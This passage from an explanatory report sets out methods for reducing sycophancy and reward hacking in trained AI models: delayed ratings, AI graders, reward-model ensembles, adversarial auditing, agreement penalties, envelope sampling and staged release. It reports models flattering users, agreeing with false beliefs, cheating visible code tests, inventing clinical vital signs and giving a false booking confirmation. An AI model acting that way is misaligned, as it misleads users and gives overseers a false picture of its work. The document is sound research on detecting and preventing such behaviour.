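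Developers also need to give the critic the right incentive. In the word puzzle that Biddulph and Carroll used, a model could raise its score by leaving out criticism of its own work. If a developer trains one model both to answer and to criticise, the reward for criticism should depend on whether the model finds real faults, and should not fall when the answer gets a worse grade.

### Waiting until the consequences are known

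Some errors become obvious only after the user has acted on an answer. Suppose a user rates a false booking confirmation 8 out of 10 immediately but 1 after arriving at the restaurant, and rates an honest report that the booking failed 3 at first and 4 later. If the company collects a share q of its ratings later, the false confirmation averages 8 − 7q and the honest report averages 3 + q, so the honest report scores higher only if q is above 62.5%. Adding a few late ratings to a large number of immediate ones would not be enough unless the company gave the late ones more weight.

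The delay also has to be long enough for harm to appear. A rating from the simulated transplant patient on the evening after the skipped dose would still have rewarded the dangerous advice. Coding tools have an advantage because they can check whether an edit is still in the program weeks later.

Delayed feedback is less relevant to the current model. At Cursor's fastest pace of one version every five hours, a rating that arrives after a week applies to a model about 33 versions old. Many users will not answer a follow-up question, and those who do may have had unusually good or bad outcomes. Late ratings may be more practical as a check on a sample of conversations than as the main reward.

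### Do AI graders remove human bias?

Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback from written rules or AI models, because they trace sycophancy to people's preferences. An AI grader lacks a person's desire to be complimented or to be right. But people write the rules, and the grader has to interpret them.

In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader score how completely clinical notes documented a doctor's conversation with a patient. Because the grading instructions rewarded notes that recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, the grader gave too much credit to notes containing plausible vital signs that nobody had mentioned. The error came from the written criteria, not from a human preference for invented measurements.

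AI graders have other biases too. Quan and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these graders can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own answers. They can also miss subtler forms of a problem, as a judge did when filtering conversations in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. An instruction to be supportive can bring the human preference for validation back into the reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the grading criteria as well as the preference data.

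The main advantage of an AI grader is that a developer can edit its instructions and apply the new version to every answer at once. Changing the preferences of millions of users is much harder. The developer must still find the error before fixing it, and cannot do so from the AI grader's own scores.

### Giving credit for uncertainty

Rewarding "I don't know" can reduce guessing, as the experiments with automatically checked answers showed. With human graders, the right amount of credit depends on how many wrong answers they approve. If p is the chance that an attempted answer is right and f is the false positive rate, and graders approve every right answer, an attempt earns on average:

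p + (1 − p) × f

Suppose a developer wants the model to answer only when its chance of being right is above 50%. If graders approve 20% of wrong answers, "I don't know" should earn a credit of 0.6. If they approve 90%, it should earn 0.95, which leaves very little room for error because the model would always guess at 0.9 and never gain by answering at 1. Giving credit for uncertainty therefore works much better if graders also check the answers.

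### Reward-model ensembles and adversarial auditing

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores, so that an error in one model has less effect on the final score. This method, called a reward-model ensemble, works best if the models make different errors. But models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same biases, and averaging can't remove an error that they all share.

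Beigi and colleagues compared an ensemble with several other defences, including their own method, adversarial reward auditing. They first train a "hacker" model to find answers that score highly on a fixed reward model. At the same time, they train an "auditor" to recognise those exploits from the reward model's activations, while the hacker earns more for avoiding detection. They then train the real assistant with this reward:

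adjusted reward = original reward × (estimated probability that the answer is genuine)^γ

A larger γ reduces the reward for suspicious answers more sharply. In the sycophancy test, genuine answers kept 82% of their reward on average and exploits kept 6%. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The sycophancy rate is how often the model gave in when a user disagreed, and code gaming means passing visible tests by cheating.

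| Training method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | Code gaming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 3.8% |
| Reinforcement learning without a defence | 67.6% | 79.2 | 56.9% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 43.7% |
| With a reward-model ensemble | 49.8% | 66.9 | 40.6% |
| With a reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | 43.1% | 70.4 | 32.3% |
| With adversarial auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 18.4% |

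Auditing nearly eliminated the rise in sycophancy and kept almost all of the gain in helpfulness. The ensemble also reduced sycophancy but lost about a third of the gain in helpfulness, and it requires the developer to train and run several reward models. Results were similar for the other two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but Beigi and colleagues did not test any larger models.

The auditor learned to recognize genuine answers mostly from answers people had preferred, so if people preferred flattery, it could learn to accept flattery. Beigi and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the preferred answers against separate measures of quality, which a developer may not have for everyday advice. They acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. Auditing is therefore better suited to the prediction gap than to the approval gap. It also requires access to the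 reward model's activations and another, delicate round of training.

### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose a correction aimed directly at sycophancy. When a user is wrong, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that agrees:

corrected reward = reward − λ × A

A is 1 if the answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

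λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(M₁ / M₀))

M₁ is the average of exp(β × reward) over the starting model's agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over its corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the ordinarily trained one, among all models that agree no more often than the starting model. The aim is to keep as much as possible of what training improved.

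In the earlier example, every correction scored 1, nine in ten agreeing answers scored 0, and the tenth, which was unusually charming, scored 5. At β = 1, M₁ is about 15.7 and M₀ about 2.7, so the penalty λ is 1.76, which brings agreement back from 79% to the original 40%. At β = 0.1, training would reduce agreement even without a penalty, so λ is zero.

The penalty does not reduce agreement below its starting level, a serious limitation if a model was already sycophantic before preference training. It also leaves the ranking among agreeing answers unchanged. In the example, charming answers grow from 10% to 94% of the agreeing answers, so the remaining sycophancy becomes more appealing.

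The developer needs a detector that can tell whether the user is wrong and whether the answer agrees. Shapira and colleagues suggest an AI judge, a small trained classifier or a probe of the model's activations. They warn that agreement is often implicit and that training may exploit the detector's errors. Training against a weak detector could therefore replace obvious flattery with subtle flattery. Suppose agreement earns one extra point, λ is 1, and the detector misses a tenth of agreeing answers because they only hint at agreement. If the starting model agrees 40% of the time, the missed answers make up 4% of its output before training, rising to 24% after training at β = 2 and 86% at β = 5.

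Shapira and colleagues have not tested their exact correction. The closest evidence comes from work by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman, which the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence announced in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024). Shapira and colleagues report that subtracting a probe's measure of agreement from the reward made best-of-N selection less sycophantic. It is unclear whether their minimal penalty preserves more of the model's usefulness than this simpler version.

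### Reducing agreement without making the model stubborn

Recent experiments suggest that developers can reduce sycophancy considerably. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compared four mitigations, including step-by-step reasoning, on three models and two datasets. The best single mitigation lowered the sycophancy rate by 23 to 28 percentage points for the Llama model, 27 to 34 for Qwen and 16 to 18 for GPT. For weaker models, gaps in knowledge seemed to limit further improvement more than the choice of mitigation did, since a model that lacks the right answer has little basis for rejecting a wrong one.

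Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite earlier studies of two other approaches. In these studies, fine-tuning on artificial examples reduced models' agreement with users' opinions on language tasks, and having the model consider a question from a third person's perspective reduced conformity in some settings.

But a model that never changes its mind is not a good assistant either. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that training against sycophancy should preserve a model's ability to respond to good reasons. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and users then object to 25 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones:

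| How the model responds to objections | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never changes its answer | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Always gives in | 25 | 15 | 70 |
| Accepts 80% of valid objections and 20% of invalid ones | 5 | 12 | 87 |

A test that counts only how often a model abandons a right answer would rank the stubborn model first, although the third model gives users more correct answers. Developers therefore need to test how models respond to valid objections as well as invalid ones.

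Making a model more confident may not help it tell valid objections from invalid ones. Yao and colleagues found that when an objection named an alternative answer, most models with further training gave up high-confidence answers as often as low-confidence ones.

### When to stop training

A KL penalty and early stopping both limit how far a model can exploit its reward, but they can limit real improvement too. In the comparison by Beigi and colleagues, the KL penalty reduced sycophancy but also lowered helpfulness by 9.1 points.

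Developers have to track the true reward to know when to stop training, and the right time differs between faults. Beigi and colleagues found that true performance on the sycophancy task rose with the training reward for a long time before the two diverged. For length bias, true performance peaked early and then declined, while for code gaming it collapsed suddenly once the model learned to exploit the tests. Developers should therefore measure each fault regularly during training and keep earlier checkpoints, because they may need to return to one by the time they see a decline.

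### Choosing which answers experts should check

Expert reviews are expensive, and a random sample of ordinary answers may contain none of the answers that training will later exploit. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling to choose better ones. It works in four steps:

1. Work out how the model would behave if the developer trained it against the current, flawed grader.
2. Sample answers from that model, giving extra weight to its rarer ones.
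3. Have experts judge the sample, and use their verdicts to correct the grader.
4. Train the original model against the corrected grader.

The method gives extra weight to rare answers because once the developer fixes the most common exploit, training may turn to another that was previously rare. For each answer, the method finds the highest probability that the answer could have after training on any reward reasonably close to the current grader's. It then samples answers in proportion to these probabilities, which form an "envelope" covering the models that training might plausibly produce.

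They tested the method on clinical notes with a small model, Qwen3-4B. A larger model rewrote the grading instructions after seeing just eight labelled notes. The notes came from the untrained model in one version of the experiment and from the envelope in the other. The table shows the results after 128 training updates.

| | Untrained model | Trained after checking ordinary notes | Trained after checking envelope notes |
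|---|---|---|---|
| Notes with three or more invented vital signs | 1.6% | 19.8% | 1.0% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.651 | 0.563 | 0.658 |

Ordinary notes were of little use because a small sample will probably miss the problem. If 1.6% of the untrained model's notes contain three or more invented vital signs, a random sample of eight has an 88% chance of including none of these (0.984⁸). Envelope sampling mainly prevented damage, since quality ended up barely higher than before training. GPT-5.6 Terra, not physicians, provided the labels and quality ratings, so we don't know how doctors would have judged the notes.

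Dandapanthula and colleagues also tested sycophancy, using trivia questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model, Qwen3.8-27B, could give only the right answer or the user's, which let them calculate the effect of training exactly. At first, it chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Optimising for a grader that rewarded agreement raised this to 37.7%. After 256 labels on ordinary answers, the error rate was still above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope answers reduced it to 2.1%.

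The method needs fewer labels, but the developer must first optimise against the flawed grader. It also assumes that the true reward is fairly close to the grader's, which developers usually can't verify, and that the experts are right. If the reviewers in the trivia test had believed the same false answers as the users, their labels would have confirmed the grader's error.

### What to test before release

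A release test should resemble the product, including any memory of past conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of conversations from 38 people to examine how context affects a model's answers. Stored user profiles had the largest effect, increasing agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even artificial conversations unrelated to the user increased it by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend safeguards for stored user information, which could mean leaving a user's opinions out of the prompt when they ask a factual question.

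A test can block a release only if the developer has decided in advance which results are unacceptable. Otherwise the company may ignore a poor score when users like the new model, much as OpenAI gave the A/B test more weight than its testers' doubts about GPT-4o. A developer could, for example, refuse to release any version whose false positive rate has risen by more than five percentage points, however high its approval. Under this rule, the company will sometimes withhold a model that users prefer.

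### Gradual release and rollback

Even good tests miss some faults, so a company can release a new version to a small share of users first. If it takes three days to notice a problem and one day to restore the old version, a release to 1% of users exposes only that 1% during those four days.

The first stage still has to be large enough to reveal rare faults. If a fault appears in 35 of every 100,000 responses, a company would need to examine about 8,600 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, assuming its monitor recognised every case. The company should also check the answers themselves, not only whether the first users approve of them.

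A trial of a few days will miss harms that take longer to appear. Months may pass before a court discovers that a citation in a lawyer's document was invented, and restoring the old model does not correct that document. The developer should also keep the withdrawn model's answers out of later training data, because the next model may learn the same behavior from them.
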